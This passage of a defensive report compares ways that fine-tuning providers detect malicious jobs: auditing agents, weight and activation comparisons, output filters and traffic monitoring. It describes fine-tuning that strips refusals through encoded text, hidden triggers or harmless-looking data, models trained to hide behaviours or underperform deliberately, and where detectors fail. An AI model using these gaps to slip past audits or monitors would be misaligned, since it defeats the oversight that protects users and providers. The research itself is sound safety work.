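No threshold on the ordinary test separates the two groups. A threshold of 8% would catch three of the seven malicious models that have a figure, and flag no benign ones. Lowering it to 4% would catch two more, but also flag three of the five benign models. It would even flag GPT-4.1 before any fine-tuning, which answered 5.3% of the requests. Each figure comes from a single audit, so small differences mean little, but the gaps between the two columns are large.

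A provider could run its test under conditions copied from each customer's file. Someone would first have to read the file and work out which conditions matter, and that is the main job of an auditing agent.

### What the agent does

Egler and colleagues gave their agent up to six tools.

| Tool | What it does |
|---|---|
| Read examples | Shows one line of the training file at a time |
| Summarise the file | Has other models read the whole file in blocks of 100 examples, report anything suspicious and combine the reports |
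| Question both models | Sends the same message to the starting model and the trained one |
| Standard test | Runs the 330 harmful requests that Qi and colleagues collected |
| Tailored test | Runs the same requests with a chosen system message, or after altering the requests and answers |
| Run code | Executes short programs, mostly to encode and decode text |

The agent can use these tools in any order. In one audit of a model trained on encoded text, the agent read three examples, worked out the encoding and sent an encoded harmful request to both models. The request confused the starting model, but the trained model answered it. At the end of an audit, the agent writes a report and gives a risk score from 0 to 10, where 0–2 means minimal risk and 9–10 means critical.

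The researchers used OpenAI's service to fine-tune all 13 models from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. They chose malicious jobs whose individual examples looked harmless, and confirmed that each resulting model would give harmful answers under the right conditions. The benign jobs used Alpaca, a collection of helpful answers called HelpSteer, data linking proteins to diseases, text in Kashmiri, and insecure code for teaching.

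The agent, Claude Sonnet 4, audited each model 20 times with each set of tools, for a total of 160 audits of malicious models and 100 of benign ones per set. An audit with two basic tools took about 24 turns and cost about $1, while the training cost $120 on average.

### Which tools helped

With the fullest set of tools and a threshold of 9, the agent flagged 56.2% of the audits of malicious models and 1% of the audits of benign ones. It flagged every malicious model in at least one audit.

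| Tools | Detection at 0% false positives | At 1% | At 5% | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% | 0.761 |
| Questions | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.563 |
| Examples | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% | 0.849 |
| Examples, questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% | 0.788 |
| Examples, questions, standard test | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% | 0.849 |
| Examples, questions, tailored test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% | 0.865 |
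| Examples, questions, summary | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% | 0.833 |
| Examples, questions, tailored test, summary | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% | 0.811 |
| Examples, questions, tailored test, summary, code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% | 0.811 |

Reading the examples was the most useful tool on its own. Without reading them, the agent didn't know what to try, so questioning the models was barely better than guessing. The standard test alone, which is closest to what providers do now, detected malicious fine-tuning in 19.4% of the audits where it was present, at a 1% false positive rate.

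Adding tools sometimes made the results worse. An agent that could both read the examples and question the models had a lower AUROC than one that could only read the examples. Adding the summary to the tailored test cut the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate from 47.7% to 4.2%. Adding code as well then raised it to 56.2%.

Those last two jumps are probably less meaningful than they look. The scores are coarse and there were only 100 benign audits, so one or two of them can determine which threshold is allowed. With the fullest set of tools, a single benign audit scored 9 or more. To avoid flagging it, a provider would apparently have to raise the threshold to 10, which would cut detection from 56.2% to 6.2%. One more benign audit scoring that high could explain the 4.2% figure for the set without code. The two sets perform almost equally at a 5% false positive rate and have identical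 AUROCs. Running code may therefore have made little difference, and the 1% false positive rate is very uncertain.

Extra tools made the scores of malicious models higher and more consistent, but they also raised the scores of some benign models.

Some kinds of malicious model were much harder to detect than others. The model trained on harmless-looking data from a misaligned model had the lowest detection rate, and the published report on it gives a score of 6. The report on the insecure-code model gives 8, so that audit would not have flagged the model at a threshold of 9. The model with a hidden trigger received some of the highest scores. Egler and colleagues suggest that Claude had probably read about such models during its training.

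Pooling several audits greatly improved detection. The researchers ran ten separate audits of a model, then gave the conclusions to a supervising agent that could read the full records and investigate further. Using only the examples and questions, this arrangement detected 49.4% of malicious cases with no false positives, compared with 5.6% for a single agent with the same tools. Pooling reduces the effect of any single odd judgement. At about $1 per audit, it costs upwards of $10 a job, still little compared with the average cost of training. But a single agent with the tailored test reached 45.3% with no false positives, so adding that one tool helped nearly as much as pooling ten audits. The researchers didn't test pooling with the fuller sets of tools.

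The choice of auditing model also mattered. With examples and questions, OpenAI's o3 detected 16.6% of the malicious models at a 1% false positive rate, and Claude detected 20.3%. Qwen 2.5 72B correctly gave benign models low scores, but it couldn't get the malicious models to reveal their behaviour. All three are now old. A current model would probably detect more, but it might also find more problems in the benign models.

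### Why benign models scored high

The published reports on the benign models give these scores, again from one audit each.

| Training data | Harmful compliance, ordinary test | Main concern in the report | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 7.3% | Slightly more borderline advice | 2 |
| HelpSteer | 2.3% | Four doubtful answers | 3 |
| Kashmiri text | 7.0% | No proper refusals in Kashmiri | 4 |
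| Insecure code for teaching | 1.7% | Unsafe code in ordinary programming tasks | 6 |
| Proteins and diseases | 7.3% | Answers about harmful uses of proteins | 6 |

The Kashmiri model refused harmful requests in English, German and French. When the agent asked in Kashmiri how to make a bomb, the model produced garbled text instead of a refusal. It also often answered harmless Kashmiri requests incoherently, so it posed little practical danger. A customer working in a language that the starting model handles badly could get a high score for this reason alone.

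The model trained on insecure code for teaching had a more serious fault. Every request in its training file included a legitimate reason for wanting the code, but the trained model also wrote vulnerable code when the agent asked for an ordinary contact form. A teacher could have submitted this job in good faith, and the model would still be risky for anyone who used its code.

The protein model gave short, confident answers where the starting model had expressed uncertainty. Egler and colleagues attribute its high scores to the agent's concern about false medical information. The protein model also answered questions about turning proteins into weapons that the starting model had refused. The Alpaca model had drifted only slightly from GPT-4.1 on the standard test (7.3% against 5.3%). But in another audit, the agent got it to answer a lightly disguised request for ways to destroy property,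 which the starting model had recognised and refused.

In several of these "false positives", the agent was therefore right that fine-tuning had weakened the model's safety. It was told to assess whether the model refused harmful requests and how dangerous its answers were, so it followed its instructions when it gave a drifted model a high score. Egler and colleagues acknowledge that a strong enough auditor can eventually get harmful answers out of a benign model. A better agent won't solve that problem if the provider keeps giving it the same instructions.

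The agent's written reports are more informative about intent than its scores. It found no evidence of intentional adversarial training in the Kashmiri model, and it concluded that the training of a model that used encoded text appeared intentionally designed to create the weakness. But it gave the same score, 6, to the benign protein model and the malicious model trained on harmless-looking data. A provider could ask the agent for a separate judgement about the job's apparent purpose, but the study did not measure how often such judgements would be right.

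### Later auditing agents

Two studies from 2026 tested whether AI agents could audit models that hide what they have learned. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama-3.3-70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country. They then trained each model not to admit to its behaviour. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model without seeing the training file, then made ten guesses about the behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

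The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits by conversation alone. The best extra tool, which used a second model to write many varied passages for the target model to continue, raised the success rate to 58.0%. Other tools lowered it. With one that adjusted the target's internal activity to make it more honest, the rate fell to 22.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues found that an agent may use a good tool too rarely, mistake noise for evidence, or fail to draw the right conclusion from the tool's results. The same problems may partly explain why success rates vary so much in Egler and colleagues' table.

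The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations, which are what a supervised fine-tuning file normally contains. However, a provider can give its agent the customer's file.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to make the trained model describe its own behaviour. They trained several hundred copies of a starting model, each with a known behaviour, and then trained one small LoRA add-on that made all the copies describe what they had learned. An auditor can attach the add-on to a new model with the same starting point and ask that model whether it does anything unusual.

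On AuditBench, an agent with this tool succeeded 59% of the time, against 53% for the next-best tool tested. That margin may overstate the method's advantage, since Sheshadri and colleagues had reported 58.0% for their best tool. A more relevant test for providers used nine models that answered encoded harmful requests but otherwise behaved normally. The method made five guesses per model. It identified the loss of refusal in 57.8% of all guesses, and at least once for seven of the nine models. Its own training had included no encoded text and no examples of training against refusal.

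Neither study provides much evidence about false alarms, because every model in AuditBench has a hidden behaviour, as do the nine encoded-text models. Shenoy and colleagues do report a worrying result from their search for models that deliberately underperform. The add-on produced descriptions of underperformance in 33.0% of answers from two models that did underperform deliberately, but also in 15.8% of answers from models with other hidden behaviours. A provider would need to know what the add-on produces for an ordinary summarisation model.

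### Comparing the weights

The provider can also check how training changed the weights, without prompting the model. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRACE, a method that compares a new model with reference models whose training is known.

1. From the same starting model, train one group of reference models to comply with harmful requests, a second to refuse them, and a third on harmless chat, maths and code.
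2. Record how each reference model's weights changed, and average the changes within each group. Call the average for the harmful group μ_harm. The midpoint between the other two averages is μ_other.
3. Express the new model's change in weights, ΔW, as closely as possible as a mixture of the two, ΔW ≈ a μ_harm + b μ_other, where neither a nor b can be negative.
4. Calculate the score, s = a / (a + b).

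For example, if the best fit has a = 0.2 and b = 0.6, the score is 0.25. Because the score is a ratio, a long training job doesn't get a high score just by changing the weights a lot.

Bao and colleagues tested the method on four models with seven or eight billion parameters. They mixed harmful examples into training files of 100 examples and compared the resulting models with two kinds of control. One kind was trained only on benign data, and the other was trained to refuse the same harmful requests.

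| Harmful examples in the file | AUROC against benign models | AUROC against models trained to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.718 | 0.843 |
| 2% | 0.843 | 0.955 |
| 5% | 0.995 | 0.998 |
| 10% or more | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The often-quoted figures of 0.995 and 0.998 therefore apply when one example in 20 is harmful. At 1%, a file of this size contained a single harmful example. The scores still rose closely with the harmful share when Bao and colleagues trained two of the models on larger sets of 10,000 varied examples, up to 10% of them harmful.

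The comparison with models trained to refuse is useful because the requests are identical and only the answers differ. TRACE responds to how the model learned to handle harmful requests, not just to their subject. A customer who adds refusals to protect a model should get a low score, whereas Reddy and colleagues' gradient filter flagged many refusals as risky and removed them.

TRACE did badly on models with a hidden trigger, a kind of attack that its reference models didn't represent. Its AUROC was 0.232, meaning these models usually scored lower than clean ones. Adding 24 reference models with the same kind of trigger raised the AUROC to 0.721, ranging from 0.563 to 0.990 depending on the starting model. With only eight, it was still about 0.35. A provider would therefore have to know about a class of attack in advance and train a fair number of reference models with it. The tests covered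 only supervised training, so they don't show whether TRACE works for reinforcement fine-tuning.

### Comparing internal activity and output

*CANARY* compares what happens inside the two models when they read the same 10 to 30 prompts. It takes the internal state h at a middle layer of each model and subtracts one from the other. A separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, breaks the difference down into features, and the method discards those that mostly reflect writing style. The score for a prompt x is the squared size of what remains:

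S(x) = |filtered(h_trained(x) − h_start(x))|²

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, and mixed harmful medical advice into benign medical data. The AUROC was 1.000 even when only 1% of the examples were harmful. Training on a benign legal persona or on random text gave an AUROC of about 0.5, which is no better than chance.

These results may not carry over to a commercial service. On three other models of up to two billion parameters, the AUROC was about 0.82 or higher when at least 5% of the data was harmful. With a small LoRA adapter it fell to between 0.82 and 0.86, which matters because Microsoft's service uses LoRA. Bao and colleagues rebuilt the method from its description and tested it on their larger models, also with LoRA, where the AUROC was 0.548 at 1% harmful data and 0.650 at 5%. Their version may differ from the original, but on this evidence a provider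 shouldn't expect a near-perfect AUROC.

*CANARY*'s false positive rate also depends partly on assumptions. The paper sets the alarm two standard deviations above the average score for clean models, and gives the rate as below 2.5% "by construction". That holds if clean models' scores follow a bell curve and the provider has measured their spread properly. Models that customers train for many different purposes would probably have a wider spread of scores than models from repeated runs of one medical task.

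*Localize-and-Detect* looks for a different attack, in which the attacker trains the model to repeat a name or sentence whenever it does a certain task. The method compares the starting and trained models' next-word probabilities on 141 tasks and selects the three that changed most. It then collects 90 answers on each of these tasks. It flags the trained model if a word or phrase appears in at least 60% of that model's answers and in none of the starting model's.

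The method identified the poisoned task in 45 of 53 Llama models where the attack had worked. The clean models used to test it were more varied than in most studies. One set had 48 clean models, each trained on a different task, and the method flagged one, two and one of them in three runs (2% to 4%). Three of those four flags were for the same model, which used the word "record" in almost every answer on the task it had learned. Another set had 30 clean models, and each run flagged only one, the same model every time.

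When the researchers searched all 141 tasks instead of the top three, false alarms rose sharply, to 21 of the 30 clean models. The auditing agents had a similar problem, because a longer investigation gives an auditor more chances to find something odd in a clean model.

A check like this could help the medical-software company find an advertisement or slogan that a stranger had planted in its dataset. It would be much less useful for distinguishing the marketing agency from the insurer, because a model can stop refusing harmful requests without repeating any particular phrase.

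### Whether the benign models had lost safety

The result for the insurer depends on how a detector treats a model that is benign but unsafe. A test covers this case only if some of its benign models became less safe during training.

| Study | Benign models | Had they lost safety? |
|---|---|---|
| Egler and colleagues | Five, on varied tasks | Some had, but only slightly on the ordinary test |
| Bao and colleagues | Chat, maths and code, then a wide mix of instructions | The researchers did not select for it |
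| *CANARY* | A legal persona and random text | No; they gave no harmful answers in the paper's test |
| *Localize-and-Detect* | 78 models trained on ordinary tasks | The test looked only for planted content |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | None | Not applicable |

Egler and colleagues come closest to testing the right distinction, and even slight drift caused them trouble. None of their benign models came near 30% harmful compliance on the ordinary test. *CANARY* gave no signal on persona training, which is reassuring for customers whose models stay safe but doesn't show how the method would score the insurer's model. Bao and colleagues removed safety, refusal and open-chat data from the benign mix for their larger jobs. That made the comparison cleaner but left out customers whose data include such material.

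TRACE is the most likely to work on drifted models, because it measures what the model learned in training rather than how it answers. In six of eight combinations of model and non-harmful training, the score stayed flat or fell as training went on. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that harmless training steadily moves the weights in a harmful direction. The two findings are compatible because the distance moved in that direction can grow without becoming a larger share of the total change.

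But Bao and colleagues also found that models with higher TRACE scores tended to be less safe, as one would expect, when they measured how often 300 of their models gave harmful answers under automated attacks designed to overcome refusals. After the researchers allowed for the type of training data and the stage of training, this link partly remained for three of the four starting models, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.52, but not for the fourth, where the correlation was −0.18. If less safe models also score higher among benign jobs, a customer whose model had become much less safe would look somewhat more malicious than one whose model had not.

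*DataShield* (2026) did examine models whose safety had been weakened by harmless training. In line with Guo and colleagues' account, the models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones internally, but they had become more inclined to comply with the harmful ones. A check for a greater internal tendency to comply would therefore flag the insurer's model as well as the agency's.

A fairer test could compare two fine-tuned copies of the same model that refuse harmful requests about equally often. The first could be a model such as Seth and colleagues' Llama-3.2-3B, which refused only 13.6% of harmful requests after training on harmless code. The second, the malicious counterpart, would be trained on code with a few harmful examples mixed in. If TRACE or an auditing agent consistently scored the second copy higher across many such pairs, it would be detecting something other than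 lost safety, though it still couldn't establish who put the harmful examples there.

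## Monitoring how the trained model is used

Once a model is in use, the customer's requests show what the customer wants from it. The insurer will send claim reports and a clinic will send clinical notes, whether or not training has weakened their models' refusals. The marketing agency removed the safeguards to get something the starting model refused, so it eventually has to ask the trained model for it. Two customers whose models look the same in an audit may therefore send very different requests.

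No public study has measured how well the way customers use their fine-tuned models distinguishes malicious customers from ordinary ones. Egler and colleagues aimed to catch malicious fine-tuning jobs before deployment and left monitoring use to future work. Most available figures are for filters on models that customers had not fine-tuned, and the rest of the evidence is largely providers' descriptions of their own systems.

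### Late, missing and misleading evidence

Monitoring may reveal misuse only after the harm is done. The agency needs only one convincing email, which it can send to thousands of people. It could also spend its first months on ordinary marketing, so early harmless use is weak evidence of innocence.

A provider may see only part of what a malicious customer does. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that threat actors may use different AI models at different points in an operation. Someone with a fine-tuned model could save it for the few requests that other models refuse. Those requests might hint at the customer's intent, but the provider would not see the rest of the operation, which explains them.

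Honest customers send harmful requests too. The moderation firm asks for threats and abuse every day. If the insurer learned that its model had drifted, it might responsibly test the model with several hundred harmful requests. OpenAI flagged Fraser and colleagues' account while they were running similar tests.

The requests may not come from the customer. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some recent misuse attempts involved stolen business credentials, which are hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour.

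### Filters on requests and answers

Microsoft filters the traffic of fine-tuned models in real time, as it does for the models it supplies. The filters are separate classifiers that run alongside the model and look for the same four kinds of harm as Microsoft's check of training data. Customers can adjust how severe content must be before the filters act. They need approval to turn the filters partly or fully off, and only customers with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible programme can get it. The moderation firm would probably need this approval, and its application would give Microsoft another chance to ask about the firm's purpose.

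Fine-tuning changes the model's weights but not those of a separate filter, so the filter keeps working after the model's own refusals have weakened. A good filter can make up for much of that loss. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes filters aimed particularly at blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In tests, the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%.

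Suppose that a provider's filter stops 95% of the harmful exchanges that a model would otherwise complete. The insurer's model answers 30% of harmful requests, so the share that gets past both the model and the filter is

0.30 × (1 − 0.95) = 1.5%

That is slightly less than the 2% that the starting model would answer with no filter. The provider could reasonably let the insurer keep using the model while it investigates, since the risk is tolerable even before the provider knows the insurer's intent.

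This reasoning holds only for harms that the filter covers. Microsoft's four categories don't include password-stealing emails, so the agency's model might lose its only protection against them when it stops refusing. The provider would then have to resolve its doubts quickly or withhold the model. The same is true if the customer has permission to switch the filters off or can download the weights.

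Anthropic's newer system has two stages. A lightweight probe of the model's internal activity screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a stronger classifier, which judges the request and the answer together. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because the probe only passes exchanges on and does not refuse them. This arrangement also cut the extra computation from 23.7% to about 1%. Testers found one serious vulnerability in more than 1,700 hours of trying to defeat the system.

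### HERALD and the false positive rates of filters

Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, tested a filter called HERALD that follows a request through the layers of the model. At each layer *l*, they first find the direction v that best separates harmful requests from harmless ones. They then measure how closely the model's internal state h points in that direction when it reads a new request x:

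pₗ(x) = (hₗ · vₗ) / (|hₗ| |vₗ|)

The result lies between −1 and 1. It tends to rise steadily from layer to layer for harmful requests, but stays near zero or fluctuates for harmless ones. A very small neural network flags requests based on seven features of this sequence of values, such as its final value, how consistently it rises and the layer where it first becomes high.

HERALD passed an average of 98.6% to 98.9% of harmless requests, depending on the model, but only 93.9% to 97.1% of Alpaca's everyday instructions. The table gives the corresponding false positive rates, along with Anthropic's figures.

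| Filter | Harmless requests | False positive rate | False alarms per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first version | Harmless queries | 0.38% (increase in refusals) | 3,800 |
| Anthropic, newer version | One month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic | 0.05% | 500 |
| HERALD | Average of seven test sets | 1.1% to 1.4% | 11,000 to 14,000 |
| HERALD | Alpaca | 2.9% to 6.1% | 29,000 to 61,000 |
| HERALD | Code and school maths | 0% | 0 |

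HERALD's average gives equal weight to all seven test sets, including code and school maths, where HERALD made no mistakes. A provider whose customers mostly send general instructions should expect an error rate closer to the one on Alpaca. Anthropic's figures are not directly comparable because its filters cover a narrower range of harms.

HERALD also detected harm less consistently than its averages on harmless requests might suggest. Mohammad and Bayazıt compared it with four separate filters using F1, a score out of 100 that balances missed harmful requests against false alarms. Across eight test sets, HERALD averaged 89.3 on OLMo2-7B, ahead of the best separate filter at 87.8, but only 84.7 to 86.3 on the other three models. On a test set of jailbreaks, it beat all four filters only with OLMo2-7B, although Mohammad and Bayazıt claim it did so with every model.

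The researchers tested all four models as their developers released them, so these results don't show how well HERALD works after a customer's training. Unlike a separate filter, HERALD depends on the model's internal states, which fine-tuning changes. When the researchers suppressed the harm signal inside Llama-3.1-8B, the model's refusal rate on jailbreaks fell from 94.5% to 61.0%. The signal and the refusals are therefore connected, so training that weakens one might weaken the other.

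There are also reasons to expect the signal to survive fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues found that drifted models still represented harmful requests as harmful, and *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* cites evidence that some internal features persist through fine-tuning. A provider could also recalculate HERALD's directions for each customer's model. This would require no further training of the model, and performance levels off at about 1,000 examples each of harmful and harmless requests. The provider would still have to check the false positive rate each time, particularly for customers who don't work in English, since most of HERALD's training data is in English.

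A filter's false positive rate also depends on how cautious the provider wants to be. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately redirected almost all biology requests to a less capable model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* found that even the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch. Anthropic said that the model's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, counting both justified triggers and mistakes.

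A classifier that flags few harmless requests on average can still flag many from people in particular fields, such as biology teachers. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that retraining the biology classifier in August cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained restricted because legitimate and dangerous requests in those fields are often hard to tell apart. Programmers had a similar problem with another of the company's classifiers, which Anthropic said would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

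Sending a doubtful request to another model inconveniences the customer less than refusing it. A fine-tuning provider could use the starting model, which still refuses harmful requests. The insurer would then get a somewhat worse summary of an alarming claim report, and the agency would get the refusal it had tried to remove.

### Comparing traffic with the stated task

The provider already has a description of the customer's task and, for a supervised job, a file of examples. It can group a month's requests by subject and compare the groups with the description and any examples. Suppose the insurer sends 50,000 requests: 49,400 are claim reports, 560 are for help with letters to policyholders, and 40 are questions about how people stage car accidents.

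The letters are a mismatch, but the staff have probably just found another use for the model. The questions about accidents could come from someone planning fraud or from an investigator who needs to recognise it. The provider can use the comparison to decide where to look, but not to determine which explanation is right.

It helps to know whether one person sent all 40 questions. Microsoft's abuse monitoring works at the level of the customer's resource, the Azure unit through which the customer uses the model. A separate Microsoft feature scores individual users for potential abuse, but only if the customer sends a user identifier with each request. If one user sent all 40, the provider would have more reason to ask the insurer about that person than to suspect the insurer.

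This kind of comparison should work best for narrow tasks, because almost any request fits a general assistant. The agency's requests would fit "persuasive email" even if they asked for an email impersonating a bank.

### Patterns across an account and human review

A provider can detect some misuse only by looking at several requests together. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports an example from OpenAI in which each request looks like ordinary research, but the series suggests an attempted cyberattack. Checking single requests therefore has the same limitation as checking single training examples.

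Microsoft scores an account's pattern of use by how often filters find harmful content, how severe that content is, and whether the behaviour seems intentional. It gives repeated jailbreak attempts as an example of intentional behaviour. But a customer who has fine-tuned the refusals away may not make such attempts, because the model already complies. The provider would then have to rely more on what the customer asks for and whether they use the answers to ask for the next step.

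Counting flags can also mislead. With a false positive rate of 0.05%, the insurer's 50,000 harmless requests would produce about 25 flags. Suppose the agency sends 500 requests, and the filter correctly flags 20 as harmful. The insurer has more flags, but they make up 0.05% of its traffic, compared with 4% of the agency's. With a 5% false positive rate, the insurer would get 2,500 flags and the agency about 44. The shares would then be 5% and 9%, which are much harder to tell apart.

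Even judging a customer by the share of its requests that are flagged can be unfair when the customer uses the same wording repeatedly. If the clinic's standard form includes a question about suicide that triggers the filter, every patient's note may be flagged. A reviewer who reads three of those notes will probably see at once that the form is the cause, but a score that counts each flag as new evidence will keep rising.

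A provider can review fewer cases by setting two thresholds. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* suggests rejecting anything that scores above a high threshold and reviewing anything in a band below it. At Microsoft, a language model usually does the review. Authorised employees may take over when the model's confidence is too low or the automated system is unavailable, and they can confirm or correct the original classification. If the review confirms abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who can usually explain or fix the problem before losing access.

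Published threat reports contain little about how monitoring works for fine-tuned models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) groups its cases under cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, conventional weapons, biological misuse, fraud and illicit distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). None of these headings is about misuse of customers' fine-tuned models. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, so the list can't show how common such misuse is.

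### Privacy and confidential traffic

To compare requests over time, a provider has to store them or information derived from them. OpenAI normally keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain requests and answers, for up to 30 days. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* introduced the same period for business use of its most capable models, including for organisations that previously had zero-retention agreements. A customer who sends one harmful request every two months would never have two of them in a 30-day log.

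Providers offer several alternatives to customers with confidential traffic.

| Arrangement | Where the provider's monitoring data go | Who reviews suspicious content |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Zero Data Retention | OpenAI doesn't keep the requests or answers | Automated systems, one exchange at a time |
| OpenAI, Zero Data Retention with Private Safety Processing | Storage that the customer controls | Automated systems; OpenAI receives only a limited signal |
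| OpenAI, Safety Retention | OpenAI may keep content that its classifiers flag | OpenAI's staff may read it |
| Microsoft, modified abuse monitoring | Microsoft doesn't store content for human review | Automated systems, if anyone |
| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer's own cloud account, if it chooses | Automated systems, then the customer's staff |

These exemptions can remove evidence that would help an honest customer. A clinic's best evidence of honest use may be thousands of ordinary clinical notes, but it may have no right to let the provider's employees read them. Microsoft acknowledges that detection may be less accurate without human review. It limits the exemption to the kinds of customer who can apply to turn off the filters, so a small clinic might not qualify even if its notes are as sensitive as a large hospital's.

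OpenAI's Zero Data Retention exemption can leave the company with a customer's training file but little record of how the customer used the model. The exemption is available for the two main interfaces for sending requests to a model, but not for files and fine-tuning jobs, which OpenAI keeps until the customer deletes them. If OpenAI has doubts about an exempt customer's job, it would do better to resolve them before releasing the model.

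OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains how Private Safety Processing is meant to recover some of the lost evidence. Automated systems examine related exchanges and report the category and severity of a problem to OpenAI, without showing its staff the content. The customer gets a full alert and can share the exchanges if it wants to appeal. If the moderation firm generated threats, OpenAI could therefore receive an accurate signal but would need the firm's cooperation to learn why.

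Anthropic is rolling out its new system in phases and, in the meantime, offering eligible organisations a temporary exemption from data retention. The system sends flags directly to the customer. This makes sense for a bank with a dishonest employee or a stolen key, because the bank wants to find the culprit and its staff are allowed to read the data. It would be a poor safeguard against the marketing agency, because the agency's own staff would be reviewing the evidence against it. A provider using such a system with fine-tuning customers it doesn't trust would need to receive at least a limited signal itself.

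Another option is aggregate analysis, in which software groups requests by subject and shows staff only the subjects and the number of requests in each group. Only the software reads the requests themselves. The provider can also hide groups below a minimum size to keep individual conversations from being recognised. With a minimum of 50, a reviewer would see the groups for the insurer's claim reports and letters but not the group of 40 questions about staged accidents. Lowering the minimum to 20 would reveal that group, along with other small groups that might identify a particular claimant.

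## Combining the evidence and setting a threshold

A flag makes it more likely that a customer is malicious, but how likely depends on the base rate, the share of all jobs that are malicious. If malicious jobs are rare, even an accurate check will flag mostly honest customers.

### From a flag to a probability

Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change a probability. It is simplest in terms of odds, here the number of malicious jobs for each benign one:

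odds after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of a flag is the check's detection rate divided by its false positive rate.

Take an invented example in which a provider receives 10,000 jobs, 50 of them malicious. With its fullest set of tools, the auditing agent that Egler and colleagues built had a detection rate of 56.2% at a false positive rate of 1%, so its likelihood ratio is 56.2. Before a flag, the odds that a job is malicious are 50 to 9,950, or 1 to 199. After a flag, they are 56.2 to 199, a probability of 22%.

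Counting the jobs gives the same answer. The agent catches about 28 of the 50 malicious jobs and flags about 100 of the 9,950 benign ones. Its precision, the share of flagged jobs that are malicious, is 28 in 128, or 22%. A flag raises the probability of malice from 0.5% to 22%, but almost four in five flagged jobs are benign.

In the study itself, about 90 of the agent's 91 flags were correct, a precision of 99%. Malicious models accounted for 160 of the 260 audits. The two cases use the same agent and threshold and differ only in base rate.

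Stefan Axelsson made this argument about detecting computer intrusions in 2000. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), most intrusion detectors that use machine learning still had false positive rates of around one in 100, and only rare exceptions reached one in 1,000. The auditing agent's rate is about the same as that of most of these detectors. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends that researchers report precision and discuss how much work the false positives would create.

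The table shows the agent's precision at several base rates, for the published false positive rate and two higher rates that the next two subsections explain.

| Base rate | Precision at 1% false positives | At 2.9% | At 5.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75% | 50% | 35% |
| 1% | 36% | 16% | 9% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 9% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 2% | 1% |

### When some benign models have drifted

The 1% figure applies to all benign jobs alike. Suppose that 10% of the benign jobs (995) had incidental drift, and that the agent flags 20% of those. Both percentages are invented, but the agent did give some benign models high scores because training had weakened their safety.

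| Kind of job | Jobs | Share flagged | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 50 | 56.2% | 28 |
| Benign, drifted | 995 | 20% | 199 |
| Benign, not drifted | 8,955 | 1% | 90 |

The provider now has about 289 false flags, which is 2.9% of the benign jobs, and precision falls to 9%.

To separate malicious customers from those whose models drifted, a provider most needs to know how much more likely a malicious job is to be flagged than a drifted one. This likelihood ratio is 56.2% divided by 20%, or 2.8, far below the ratio of about 56 between malicious and undrifted jobs.

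The same flags are much better at finding unsafe models. If all the malicious and drifted models are unsafe, then 227 of the 317 flagged models (72%) are unsafe. That may be enough to justify holding a model back for more tests, but it is far from enough to accuse the customer.

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) measured a similar effect in detectors of AI agents hijacked by instructions planted in the material they read (*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*). One detector caught 77.1% of the hijacked runs. It flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs, but 38.7% of "hard negatives", harmless runs that are easy to mistake for attacks. Its likelihood ratio was therefore about 6.5 against ordinary runs and 2 against hard negatives.

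That detector had a fairly high AUROC of 0.879 on a mixture of ordinary harmless runs and hard negatives. But if 2% of runs were attacks, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9% if they were all hard negatives. To predict how well an auditing agent will perform on its own service, a provider therefore needs to know how many of its customers' models have drifted and how often the agent flags them.

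### How uncertain the 1% figure is

Egler and colleagues' 1% false positive rate comes from 100 audits, one of which was flagged. The 95% confidence interval for that rate is roughly 0.03% to 5.4% (exact Clopper–Pearson method).

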